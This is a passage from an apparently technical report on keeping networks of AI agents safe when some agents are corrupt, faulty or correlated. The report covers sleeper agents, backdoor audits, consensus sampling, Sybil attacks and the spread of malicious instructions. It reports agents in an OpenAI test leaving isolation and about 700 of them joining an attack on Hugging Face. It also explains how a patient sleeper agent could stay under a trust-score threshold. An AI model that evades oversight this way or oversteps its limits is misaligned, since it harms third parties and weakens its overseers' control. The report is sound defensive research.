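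The auditor's failures also seem to be partly systematic. It found a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but excessive deference to users in only 17 of 64. Giving it summaries of conversations from Petri, another auditing program, changed these figures to 37 and 41. If every run had an independent 35.5% chance of success, ten runs would find the hidden behaviour almost 99% of the time. Repeating the same audit will help much less if the auditor keeps looking in the wrong place, so a different kind of auditor may be better.

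AuditBench sets a harder task than agents in a network would face, because those agents only need to know whether a neighbour is corrupt, not exactly how. But all 56 models have a planted behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often an auditor would accuse an innocent model.

Even weak audits could be useful if their failures were independent. Suppose each honest agent has a 35.5% chance of detecting a corrupt neighbour and never accuses an honest one. A corrupt agent with 90 honest neighbours would then face about 32 accusations, so a majority vote among its 100 neighbours would clear it. But expelling every agent with at least 25 accusations would remove about 95% of the corrupt agents. It would remove almost no honest ones if the corrupt agents were scattered at random, since hardly any honest agents would have 25 corrupt neighbours. An attacker who chose the corrupt agents' positions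 could get at least 40 honest agents expelled. If all the honest agents run the same model and overlook the same things, however, 90 audits may detect little more than one would.

### Agents that wait for a trigger

A *sleeper agent* behaves well until a particular trigger appears, so an earlier audit may find nothing wrong. In *DynaTrust*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) propose judging agents by their conduct over time. A small language model screens every instruction that one agent sends to another and refers any doubtful instruction to a jury of agents with relevant expertise. The system weights each juror's vote by its trust in that juror and by the juror's confidence.

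Each agent has a trust score, which is roughly the proportion of its past actions that were safe, with unsafe actions counting much more heavily. If the score falls below 0.3, the system disconnects the agent and replaces it with a new copy that doesn't have its memory.

Li and colleagues tested DynaTrust on programming tasks with four multi-agent frameworks and five language models. It blocked 92.4% of attacks on average, compared with 48.7% for AgentShield, an earlier defence, and wrongly flagged 2.2% of harmless tasks. A stricter rule that isolates an agent after one failed check blocked slightly more attacks (94.8%) but flagged 15.3% of harmless tasks. It also reduced the share of harmless tasks the agents completed successfully from 85.4% to 66.5%.

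DynaTrust is slower at removing the attacker than at blocking attacks. In a case study with 20 attacks over 100 turns, the sleeper agent's trust score had dropped sharply by turn 7, but the system didn't isolate the agent until turn 69. A more patient attacker could last longer. If an unsafe action counts ten times as much as a safe one, then under Li and colleagues' update rule, an agent that had taken 700 safe actions could take 163 unsafe ones before its score fell below 0.3.

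The attacks in these tests were also fairly obvious, since Li and colleagues based them on AdvBench, a collection of openly harmful requests. A jury might not notice a subtle bug in a program. Li and colleagues acknowledge that malicious agents could defeat the system if they made up most of the experts in some field. Replacing a sleeper agent with a new copy only helps if the corruption is in its memory, because the copy will still have any trigger built into the model.

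### Safety without identifying the corrupt models

If corrupt models are so hard to identify, it may be better to find a way of using a group of models safely without knowing which ones are corrupt. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, propose such a method. They are concerned with harms that no inspection of an answer can reliably detect, such as a hidden message in an image or a concealed vulnerability in a program. Their method instead compares how likely each of several models was to produce the answer:

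1. Pick one of the *k* models at random and have it produce an answer.
2. Calculate the probability with which each model would have produced exactly that answer.
3. Take the average of the *s* lowest probabilities, where *s* is the number of models assumed to be safe, and divide it by the average of all *k*. Accept the answer with the resulting probability.
4. If the answer is rejected, start again. After *R* rejections, give no answer.

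For example, suppose two of three models are assumed to be safe, and the models would produce a particular answer with probabilities of 1%, 2% and 3%. The two lowest probabilities average 1.5% and all three average 2%, so the method accepts the answer 75% of the time. Now suppose a malicious model would produce a harmful answer with a probability of 90%, and the other two with a probability of 0.001% each. The method accepts this answer about once in 30,000 times.

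In each round, the probability of producing and accepting a particular answer equals the average of the *s* lowest probabilities the models assign to it. This can't be higher than the average for the safe models. Over *R* rounds, the risk of a harmful answer is therefore at most *R* times the safe models' average risk. This limit holds even if nobody knows which models are safe or has defined what counts as harmful.

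However, the method sometimes gives no answer. How often this happens depends on the overlap between the safe models, meaning how much of their probability they assign to the same answers. With two safe models out of three and an overlap of 20%, the chance of getting no answer is at most 35% after ten rounds and 12% after twenty. But going from ten rounds to twenty also doubles the upper bound on the risk.

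The method works better for yes-or-no decisions and other short answers than for long texts, where even two harmless models may have almost no overlap because each would word its answer differently. The guarantee against frequent refusals also requires a safe majority. If only one model is safe, setting *s* to 1 still limits the risk, but the others can force the method to refuse every time, so it prevents what this report calls capture but not sabotage.

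Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on 30 image prompts, with one of three sources hiding a made-up credit card number in its images. Consensus sampling never returned such an image, whereas picking a source at random would return one a third of the time. It gave no answer for 37% of the prompts when allowed one round, and answered all of them when allowed four. The test was simple because the malicious source always produced the same image for a given prompt and key, so its images were easy to distinguish by their probabilities.

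The guarantee is useful only when the safe models are very unlikely to cause the harm. Kalai (2025), in a talk also called *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, gives the example of models that users can trick into harmful answers perhaps 5% of the time. Multiplying that risk by ten gives a limit of about 50%, which is too high to be useful. The method is more promising for hidden messages and deliberate backdoors, which a safe model should almost never produce by chance.

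Consensus sampling also needs somebody trustworthy to run the models and read their true probabilities. If a malicious agent could report its own probabilities, it could produce a harmful answer and claim that it was as unlikely as the other agents to give that answer. All the probabilities would then look equal, and the method would accept the answer. The method therefore suits one operator running several models better than a network of agents that see only each other's messages.

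*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant that always gives an answer. If it rejects every candidate in *R* rounds, it uses a second rule to choose one of them. This adds (1 − Z)^R · ρ to the limit on the risk, where Z is the probability of accepting an answer in a single round and ρ is the probability that the second rule returns a harmful one. The paper argues that the added risk becomes negligible with enough rounds. But if the models overlap so little that Z is one in a million, the second rule still chooses almost every answer after ten rounds, and the risk is close to ρ.

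## What if one attacker runs many of the agents?

Every guarantee so far limits the number of malicious agents out of a known total, so it depends on the network being able to count its members. Suppose one owner runs 100 malicious agents in a network of 10,000, far below the one-third limit for fully linked agents. If the owner adds another 4,850, malicious agents make up a third of the network, and exact agreement is no longer guaranteed. If the owner instead adds 10,000, there are 10,100 malicious agents and 9,900 honest ones, so the owner can win any majority vote.

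One program can answer under 10,000 names, so the new members don't have to be separate agents. Expelling them does little good if their owner can register replacements.

A developer that starts all 10,000 agents itself, as OpenAI did for the Navier–Stokes problem, knows how many there are. The problem arises in open networks, where strangers can add agents.

### The owners behind Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened in January 2026 and listed more than 1.6 million agents by early February, according to Fortune (2026). The security company Wiz found the site's database open to anyone. Its *Hacking Moltbook* (2026) reports 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 owner accounts, an average of 88 agents per owner. The site didn't limit how fast anyone could register agents, so a simple program could have added millions.

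The average doesn't show how much influence any one owner had. Each owner would have controlled about 0.006% of the agents if all owners had 88, but one owner would have controlled nearly 99% if every other owner had just one. Wiz doesn't report how many agents each owner had, or show that each account belonged to a different person. Some of the "agents" may also have been people, since anyone could post as an agent with a simple web request. Wiz concludes that the site was largely humans running fleets of bots, which is plausible but doesn't follow from an average.

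### Why names can't be counted

Douceur named this kind of attack in *The Sybil Attack* (2002). He argued that a large network can't prevent it in practice unless a trusted authority vouches for each member's identity. Without one, an agent can find out whether two strangers are run by different parties only by testing them or asking other members.

The test has to be something that two agents could do but one couldn't. For example, the agent can demand replies within a short time, ask each stranger to store a large amount of random data, or set each one a puzzle. For the puzzle, the agent sends each stranger a random number. The stranger has to try adding different characters to it until a hash function, which scrambles any text into a string of bits, produces a string ending in, say, 40 zeros. Finding an answer takes about a trillion attempts, but the agent can check it by running the hash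 function once.

These tests have to be easy enough for the weakest honest agent to pass, so an attacker with 10,000 times as much computing power can pass as 10,000 agents at once. An agent testing strangers also has to test them all simultaneously. Otherwise, even a weak attacker can use the same computer to pass under any number of names, one after another. Storage tests can catch such an attacker later, because the agent can keep asking for pieces of the data, but honest agents then have to use most of their storage for the test too.

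Letting members vouch for newcomers gives the attacker another way in. Suppose there are 100 malicious agents and a newcomer needs 101 members to vouch for it. If the honest agents run their tests at different times, one malicious agent can pass the tests of 101 honest agents under one name and those of another 101 under a second name. The attacker then has at least 101 names in the network, enough to vouch for as many more as it likes.

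Some systems implicitly depend on an authority. For instance, a network that allows one member per internet address relies on the organisations that hand out addresses. Douceur warns that an unrelated change in how they do this could remove the protection. Avoiding authorities altogether has proved difficult. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* covers 90 papers, about half of which either propose certification or offer no solution.

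### Counting links instead of names

*SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2008; first presented in 2006) describes a defence that relies on links being harder to get than names. Each link connects two people who know and trust each other. An attacker can invent any number of fake members and link them to one another, but it has to fool an honest member to link a fake one to them. If the attacker has few of these *attack links*, the fakes form a large group with few links to everyone else. An expander can't contain such a group, so the group's presence reveals the attacker.

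Searching the whole network for the group would be impractical, so members use random walks, which move from member to member along randomly chosen links. A network is *fast-mixing* if a short walk is about equally likely to end on any link, wherever it started. Expanders have this property. But a short walk from an honest member rarely reaches the fakes. With a million honest members and 1,000 attack links, a ten-step walk from a random honest member crosses an attack link at most 1% of the time.

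In SybilGuard, every member sets a random rule in advance for forwarding walks, which pairs each incoming link with a different outgoing link. Two walks that cross the same link in the same direction therefore follow the same route from then on. The verifier, a member checking a newcomer, accepts the newcomer if their walks meet.

In a network of a million, each walk has about 2,000 steps, which makes the walks of two honest members very likely to meet. A fake member's walk can enter the honest region only through an attack link. All walks that enter through the same link follow the same path and differ only in how many steps they have left. The attacker can register one fake for each number of remaining steps, so each attack link admits up to about 2,000 fakes. With about 500 attack links, the fakes can outnumber a million honest members.

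Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, in *SybilLimit* (2008), reduced this to about ten fakes per attack link by using many short walks instead of one long one. In their simulation of a network with a million honest members and about 11 million links, the method works like this:

1. Each member sends out 10,000 walks of ten steps, each under a new set of forwarding rules, and registers its identity at the last link of every walk.
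2. The verifier notes the last links of 10,000 walks of its own.
3. It rejects any newcomer that hasn't registered at one of those links.
4. It counts how many newcomers each link has admitted, and rejects a newcomer that would push a link's count far above the average.

Two honest members share four or five last links on average, and only about 1% of pairs share none. The attacker can't register nearly as freely, because each attack link allows at most ten different false walks under any one set of rules. The counts in step 4 are necessary because a few of the verifier's own walks will cross an attack link, and the attacker can claim that those walks ended anywhere.

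Yu and colleagues prove that in a network with *n* honest members, if the number of attack links stays well below n/log n, the number of fakes accepted per attack link grows at most like log n. Nearly all honest verifiers also accept nearly all honest members. Other methods based on mixing can't do much better, because an attacker can attach a few fakes to each attack link without noticeably slowing the walks.

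The guarantee depends on the number of attack links, which is large in the running example. If 100 malicious agents are scattered among 10,000 agents with 100 links each, they have about 9,900 links to honest agents. At ten fakes per link, the network could admit 99,000 fakes, or ten for every honest agent. Keeping the fakes below a third of the network would require fewer than 495 attack links, or about five per malicious agent. The links used for this defence must therefore be much harder to obtain than ordinary messaging channels, even though extra links help with most of the other problems in this report.

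### Do real networks fit the assumptions?

The defence assumes that the honest members form a fast-mixing region, that there are few attack links, and that the verifier is honest. An honest agent acting as the verifier can rely on the last assumption because it knows it is honest, but the other two are more doubtful.

Yu and colleagues tested SybilLimit on two social networks, Friendster and LiveJournal, and on a network of co-authors built from DBLP, a database of research papers. Walks of 10 to 15 steps were enough for the method to work well, and they took this as the first evidence that real social networks are fast-mixing.

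Mohaisen, Yun and Kim measured mixing directly in *Measuring the Mixing Time of Social Graphs* (2010) and found that it was much slower. Even for a fairly loose standard of randomness, the slowest starting points needed walks of at least 1,500 to 2,500 steps on LiveJournal, and 100 to 400 on DBLP, YouTube and Facebook. The earlier tests had shown faster mixing partly because Yu and colleagues had first removed everybody with fewer than five links. When Mohaisen and colleagues did the same to DBLP, the network shrank from 614,981 members to 145,497, so the defence would have excluded about three-quarters of the honest members.

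Longer walks exclude fewer people, but they also cross attack links more often and allow more fakes per link. By Mohaisen and colleagues' rule of thumb, SybilLimit works while the number of attack links is below the number of honest members divided by the length of the walks. With a million honest members, the limit is 100,000 attack links for ten-step walks but only 667 for 1,500-step walks. The measurements somewhat overstate the problem for the defence, because most members mix faster than the slowest ones, although still more slowly than Yu and colleagues had assumed. A network could serve the majority and turn away the rest.

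Attack links may also be less scarce than these defences assume. Alvisi, Clement and colleagues cite evidence in *SoK* (2013) that people accept fake accounts as friends much more often than the designers expected. In their own test on Facebook data, the attacker tried to create as many attack links as there were links between honest members. SybilLimit worked very well when 1% of the attempts succeeded, but got worse quickly as the success rate rose further.

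They also point out that honest people form tightly knit communities with few links between them. To a member of one community, another honest community can look like a group of fakes. The two assumptions may even conflict. *Keep your friends close* reports that networks mix more slowly when their links represent real acquaintance or intensive contact, so the walks may work worst in the networks whose links are hardest to fake.

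A designer can make an AI network mix fast by linking the agents at random, as in the random-looking graph. But the random walks are needed only when the designer can't tell which newcomers are fake, and in that case random linking gives the fakes as many honest neighbours as any other agent, so attack links are no longer scarce.

Alvisi and colleagues recommend a more modest goal, in which each honest member identifies only a trustworthy group around itself. The member takes random walks through the network that keep jumping back to where they started, and ranks other members by how often the walks visit them, adjusted for their number of links. This works if the member belongs to a fast-mixing community with few links to the outside. This method would help an agent find a few reliable assistants, but if all 10,000 agents are voting, the agent still can't tell how many of the votes from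 outside its community are fake.

### What else could a network count?

Other membership rules count something an attacker can't create by inventing names, but each leaves the network vulnerable to anyone who can get enough of it.

| Membership rule | What it counts | Who could get a majority |
|---|---|---|
| SybilLimit | links to honest members | somebody who wins the trust of enough members |
| Proof of work | computing power | the owner of enough data centres |
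| Stake | money deposited | a rich buyer, or several acting together |
| Permissioned membership | names on an approved list | the authority that keeps the list, or a thief with its signing key |
| Agent identifiers | registered agents | anyone who can register enough agents |
| Identifiers that name a company | legal persons | somebody who sets up enough companies |
| Credentials tied to a person | human beings | a dishonest issuer, or somebody who buys or steals enough credentials |

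Proof of work, which Bitcoin uses, is a continuous version of the puzzle test. Members keep solving puzzles, and their influence depends on how much computing power they use. An attacker gains nothing by using 10,000 names, because it must divide the same computing power among them. But it can take over if it has more computing power than all the honest members together. If the members are AI agents, the company whose data centres they run in might have that much.

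A network could also charge each agent a fee to join, say $10. The 9,900 honest agents would then pay $99,000 in total, but the owner of the 100 malicious ones could reach a third of the network by spending another $48,500. Raising the fee increases both sums in proportion, so it deters honest members as well as attackers. A fee works best when a successful attack isn't worth much.

With stake, members put down a deposit, and their influence depends on its size. As with computing power, an attacker gains no influence by dividing its money among many names. The attacker gets its deposit back unless someone proves it misbehaved, so the attack may cost little more than the temporary use of the money. The network can confiscate the deposit of an agent that signs two contradictory messages, since anyone can check the signatures. It can't do the same to an agent that votes for a false answer, because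 an honest agent might have made the same mistake.

An authority that keeps a list of approved members can avoid selling influence. Yu and colleagues note that requiring a social security or driving licence number would make a Sybil attack much harder. But people all over the world would have to trust the same authority, and some would refuse to hand over sensitive information. The authority is also a single point of failure, like the hub of a star network. An attacker who corrupts it can approve as many of their own agents as they like.

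An agent identifier helps other agents recognise an agent they have dealt with before and judge it by its past behaviour. But 10,000 agents with valid identifiers may still have the same owner, so limiting each owner's influence requires knowing who the owners are. Recording the company responsible for each agent isn't enough if one person can cheaply set up many companies. In its account of Moltbook, Wiz says developers are still working out what an agent's identity should consist of.

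Credentials that tie each agent to a person would let the network give every person one vote, however many agents they run. At Moltbook's average of 88 agents per owner, 10,000 agents would belong to about 114 people. The one-third limit would then apply to people, so 38 dishonest owners could break the network.

Credentials also have to stay secret. Moltbook's open database contained the login tokens of all its agents, so until the site secured the database on 31 January 2026, anyone who found it could act as any agent. A correct list of owners would not have prevented this. Even when every owner is a different, honest person, their agents may all be copies of one model with the same flaw.

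## What if the agents share the same flaw?

Suppose 31 agents, all linked to each other, can tolerate 10 faulty ones. If each agent fails in a tenth of decisions, independently of the others, more than 10 fail at once in about one decision in 8,000. If all 31 run the same model, and it has a flaw that shows up in a tenth of decisions, they all fail together in one decision in ten. This is a *correlated fault*, a failure that affects many agents at once because of a shared cause. The average number of failures per decision is 3.1 in both cases, but tolerating 10 faulty agents only helps when the failures are spread across different decisions.

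A designer can divide the agents among several model families, each a group of models that one developer built on the same base. The table assumes that the families are as equal in size as possible, that all the agents in a family fail together in 10% of decisions, and that the families fail independently.

| Model families among 31 agents | Families that must fail to exceed the limit of 10 | How often this happens |
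|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 in 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 in 19 |
| 7 | 3 | 1 in 39 |
| 10 | 4 | 1 in 78 |
| 31 | 11 | 1 in 8,000 |

Splitting the 31 agents into two families, of 15 and 16, nearly doubles the risk compared with running them all on one model, because a failure in either family is enough to exceed the limit. Four families of about eight agents each have half the risk of one family, but that is still more than 400 times the risk with 31 independent agents.

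No choice of links changes these figures. Expansion limits how many honest agents a given number of faulty ones can surround, but a shared flaw increases the number of faulty agents.

A shared flaw also saves an attacker work. In the running example, the attacker had to corrupt 1,000 of the 10,000 agents. If all the agents run one model, a message that tricks one copy will probably trick most of the others. With four families of 2,500 agents each, a trick that works on one family gives the attacker 2,500 agents. If the original 1,000 belong to the other families, the attacker then controls 3,500, which is more than even a fully linked network can tolerate.

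### Do different models make different mistakes?

Engineers faced this question long before language models. In the 1970s, some proposed *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write the same program and the computer takes a majority vote of the results. The method relies on the teams making different mistakes. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification, and the researchers ran them all on a million test cases. Versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

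Language models have more in common than those students' programs did, because developers train them on overlapping text with similar methods. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. Some of this difference is to be expected, since one wrong answer is often more plausible than the others. But more accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. On this leaderboard, having the same developer added only about 2 percentage points to a pair's rate of agreement on errors, while raising one model's accuracy by a standard deviation added more than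 5.

In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested whether voting makes language models more truthful. They collected 125 answers to each question from five models that anyone can download, and combined them in five ways, including a majority vote and a vote weighted by confidence. Across four sets of yes-or-no questions, no method was consistently more accurate than taking a single answer. On a set of competition mathematics problems, when several models were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time.

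The researchers also gave the models random strings of characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. Knowledge couldn't help with this task, yet some pairs of models still agreed more often than chance would explain, so shared knowledge can't be the only reason models answer alike. Each question set had 100 questions or fewer, so the study could have missed a modest benefit from voting.

### How many independent votes is a panel worth?

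Correlation between errors runs from 0, when one agent's errors reveal nothing about another's, to 1, when both are always wrong together. (It can also be negative.) If *k* agents have an average correlation of φ, a standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent votes they are worth:

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine language models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Their average correlation was 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. As the panel grows, the number of effective votes levels off at 1/φ, so 10,000 agents with the same average correlation would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes.

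All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, although fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. When the models all agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. The questions were hard to mark, because Kohli used the majority opinion of 100 people as the right answer and people often disagreed. But even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were worth fewer than three independent votes. Panels of ten people were worth four to six independent votes, by a rough estimate.

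Even a much weaker correlation invalidates the calculation for 31 agents. Suppose each agent still fails in a tenth of decisions on average, but some decisions are harder than others, giving any two agents' failures a correlation of 0.1. If the difficulty follows a beta distribution, a common choice for such models, more than 10 agents fail in about one decision in 24. With a correlation of 0.39, this rises to one in nine, slightly worse than a single model's one in ten.

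Other measurements vary widely. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, while the correlation between human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), models estimated unfamiliar quantities, and 30 estimates from different models were worth about 1.65 independent ones.

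Mistakes in the answer key can make these correlations look too high, because all the models that give the true answer are then marked wrong together. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) first measured a correlation of 0.43 between models from different developers, which fell to 0.21 after a provisional review of the scoring. The study had only 41 questions, but a change this large is a reason to treat any single figure with caution. Even a correlation of 0.21 would limit a panel of any size to the equivalent of fewer than five independent votes.

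### Honest agents that approve something wrong

Most of the theorems discussed so far assume a limit only on the number of malicious agents, but honest agents can be wrong too. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) examines agents that follow the procedure perfectly but still approve something they shouldn't. For example, several AI reviewers might consider a request to give a program write access to a company's live systems. Each reads the same documents, votes once, and signs its vote, as the protocol requires. But they all overlook a security rule that forbids this access, so they approve the request.

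He and Yu add two quantities to the usual fault bound *f*. The first, *e*, is the largest number of honest agents that might wrongly approve the same bad proposal. The second, *u*, is the largest number that might fail to support a good one, because they reject it, abstain or answer too late. In a network of *n* agents, the number of votes needed for approval, *q*, then has to meet three conditions:

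- *q* must be greater than *f* + *e*, so that a bad proposal can't pass.
- 2*q* − *n* must be greater than *f*, so that two conflicting proposals can't both pass.
- *q* must be no greater than *n* − *f* − *u*, so that a good proposal can pass.

The second condition is the familiar requirement that any two winning groups share an honest agent. It doesn't involve *e* or *u*, because an agent that is merely mistaken still votes only once.

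Suppose the 10,000 agents in the running example belong to four families of 2,500, and every vote reaches everyone. The designer wants to stop a bad proposal even if two whole families wrongly approve it. Those 5,000 votes plus 1,000 malicious ones make 6,000, so the threshold must be at least 6,001. The designer also wants a good proposal to pass even if one family wrongly rejects it and the malicious agents don't vote. That leaves 6,500 votes, so the threshold can be at most 6,500. Any threshold from 6,001 to 6,500 meets both goals. But if three families might approve the same bad proposal, the threshold has to be at least 8,501, and any one family can then block every proposal. If all the agents run one model, up to 9,000 honest agents might make the same mistake, and no threshold works.

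Adding more copies of a model doesn't help. If the copies have enough votes to approve a proposal, the chance of approving a bad one is at least the chance that the model makes that mistake. He and Yu also prove that counting votes can never guarantee a correct decision without some further assumption. The same signed votes could appear whether the proposal is safe or unsafe, and a rule based only on votes would give the same result in both cases. The network needs a reliable check on the proposal itself, independent evidence, or a limit on how many honest agents can be wrong together.

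That last limit, *e*, is hard to establish. A designer can test the agents on problems with known answers, but a few hundred tests can't show that a joint failure happens less than once in a million cases. An attacker could also look for a kind of proposal that the tests left out. He and Yu recommend repeating the tests whenever a model or tool changes. Their paper sets out the theory and a hypothetical example with seven reviewers, but reports no experiments.

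### One source behind many votes

Agents with nothing else in common may still rely on the same information. In a second paper, *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026), He and Yu propose counting how many separate things would have to fail to mislead enough agents to decide a vote. If a decision needs three votes out of five and three of the agents read the same sensor, the count is one, even if those three agents run models from three different companies.

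By this measure, adding agents without raising the threshold can never make the network safer, because any group that was large enough to approve a proposal still is. In the running example, where the threshold is 5,501 votes, one faulty search engine used by 6,000 agents could be enough to cause a bad decision. If the agents were divided equally among ten search engines, six would have to fail.

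In a simulation by He and Yu, three reviewers voted on unsafe changes to a computer system, and two votes were enough to approve a change. When all three reviewers read the same corrupted evidence, they approved 97.3% of the changes if they were copies of one model and 96.8% if they were different models. When three copies of one model read evidence from separate sources, only one of which was corrupted, they approved 6.7%.

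The comparison left out flaws in the models themselves, so it doesn't show that diverse evidence matters more than diverse models. It also used simulated reviewers rather than language models, and the researchers set in advance the probability that a corrupted source would mislead each one. The results depend on these assumptions, and real reviewers might behave differently. For instance, a careful model might notice that the evidence looked suspicious.

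To find out, He and Yu designed a benchmark of 120 tasks, 80 with an unsafe proposal and 40 with a safe one. In one task, an agent proposes to delete a copy of a database that is still in use. A monitoring service wrongly reports that the database is receiving no queries, while the network traffic and the database's own records show that it is. The benchmark compares three copies of one model with three different models, and gives each group either the same corrupted evidence or three separate sources. The paper gives no results from real models, so it remains unclear how much different models and separate sources each help.

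A count of separate causes can also be wrong if the list of causes is incomplete. Two databases may look independent because nobody knows that both copy their entries from a third. He and Yu recommend treating sources as shared when their origin is unknown, which is safer but may leave the network with too few independent sources to approve anything.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of a large group of agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, describes the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly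 to learn how the test would be scored.

No agreement protocol could have handled this many faulty agents, because even a fully linked network of 1,200 can tolerate at most 399. If each agent had joined independently with a probability of 0.1, only about 120 would have taken part.

However, the number of participants doesn't prove that they shared a flaw. Agents with the same tendencies might behave alike without any contact, but these agents were in contact and could also have persuaded each other. Repeating the test without the message board could separate the two explanations. If about as many agents still attempted an attack, shared tendencies would be the better explanation.

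About 500 agents on the board didn't join the attack. Some may have refused, but others may have been working on something else or never have read the relevant messages. An agent that stays out of an attack does little to protect anyone unless it also objects where the other agents can see it, or alerts a person. If any of the agents did so, it wasn't enough to stop the attack, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the company discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

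A designer who wants some agents to object when the rest go wrong therefore needs more than a large number of agents. Some of them must not share the flaw that makes the others go wrong.

### Does mixing models help?

Mixing models can greatly reduce the correlation between their errors, but choosing models from different developers is not a reliable way to do this. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had models judge which of two answers was better. Leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different versions of Google's Gemini. Pairing a leading model with one that anyone can download gave a correlation of only 0.07. The downloadable models were less accurate on this test, so a designer would have had to accept weaker judges to get more independent errors. On a second test, the leading models had little advantage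 in accuracy.

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) also predicted that a checker from a different family would share fewer errors with the original judge, but found that it didn't. The benefit depended instead on how much their errors actually differed. Replacing the judge's verdicts with those of the team whose errors were least like the judge's raised the score by 10 points, while using the most similar team raised it by 3. The best team paired a model that was reluctant to commit with a more decisive one. This comparison covered only six arrangements, so it is suggestive at best.

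Two models may also be independent on one task but not on another. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini across 62 tasks. In Kohli's study, versions of Claude and Gemini were the most correlated pair, at 0.60. A designer would therefore have to measure correlation on the kind of decision the network will make.

Even when mixing models helps, the group can be less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but there was no way to tell which one from the vote. Kohli's panel of nine did up to 6.5 percentage points worse than its best member, and weighting the votes by each model's accuracy made almost no difference. Each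 extra model also adds to the cost of running the network.

These comparisons are somewhat unfair to mixed panels. The researchers could identify the best model only because they already had the right answers, which a designer may not have. More importantly, the tests measured ordinary mistakes on hard questions. A designer who fears a hidden backdoor in one developer's models has a better reason to mix models from different developers, because the others are unlikely to contain the same backdoor. Losing 6 points of accuracy may be worthwhile to keep one backdoor from controlling every agent. This protection would be weaker if an attacker had planted the backdoor in public text that several developers used for training.

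Any mixture of current models is likely to share some failures. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 15 leading models were all wrong on about 3% of questions, far more than their average pairwise correlation would suggest. That estimate rests on few cases (16 of 480 questions in one set and 6 of 200 in another), but it shows why averages can mislead. If every available model fails on the same 3% of decisions, using ten model families can't reduce the risk below 3%, even where the table at the start of this section gives a lower figure. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues suggest getting information from outside the models, for example by running a program to see whether it works, searching for documents, or asking a person.

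The designer must also keep the agents from adopting one another's views before they vote. Suppose five reviewers must all approve a proposal, and each wrongly approves a bad one with an independent probability of 0.1. All five make this mistake once in 100,000 cases. But if they first discuss the proposal and everyone adopts the majority's view, three initial mistakes are enough to pass a bad proposal, which happens about once in 117 cases. Requiring five votes then gives no more protection than requiring three. *Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums* (2026) makes the same point about reviewers that average their opinions before voting.

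## Do more links also help an attack spread?

Most of the guarantees so far assume a fixed number of malicious agents and limit the damage they can do. But a language-model agent can turn malicious because of something it reads, so that number can grow. If one corrupt agent persuades two neighbours to follow an instruction and pass it on, the attack spreads along the same links that the honest agents rely on for defence.

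### When does an infection persist?

Epidemiologists have a simple model for this. Each agent is either healthy or infected, which here means that it follows the malicious instruction and passes it on. An infected agent turns each healthy neighbour at a rate β. It recovers at a rate δ, and can then catch the infection again. *Epidemic Spread in Human Networks* (2011) gives an equation for pᵢ, the probability that agent *i* is infected:

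dpᵢ/dt = β(1 − pᵢ) Σⱼ aᵢⱼpⱼ − δpᵢ

Here aᵢⱼ is 1 if agents *i* and *j* are linked and 0 otherwise. The first term covers new infections and the second covers recoveries. The equation is a *mean-field* approximation because it treats the states of neighbouring agents as independent.

While infections are rare, 1 − pᵢ is close to 1. Summing over neighbours multiplies a pattern of infection by at most λ₁, the largest eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix. The infection therefore grows and persists if βλ₁ is greater than δ, or equivalently if β/δ exceeds 1/λ₁, and dies out if βλ₁ is smaller than δ.

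In a regular graph, the largest eigenvalue λ₁ equals the degree, so the ring lattice and the random-looking graph have the same threshold of 1/100. For a star with *m* outer agents, *Epidemics models in Networks* (2025) gives λ₁ = √m. Because its hub can infect everyone, a star of 10,000 agents has almost the same threshold as the other two layouts with only a fiftieth of their links.

Suppose an infected agent has a 0.1% chance per hour of infecting each healthy neighbour. With 100 links, it infects about one neighbour every ten hours at first. If agents take 20 hours to recover on average, each infected agent initially infects about two others before it recovers, and the equation predicts that the infection will settle at half the network. If they take 15 hours, it settles at a third, which is too many for exact agreement even in a fully linked network. If they take less than ten hours,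 the infection dies out.

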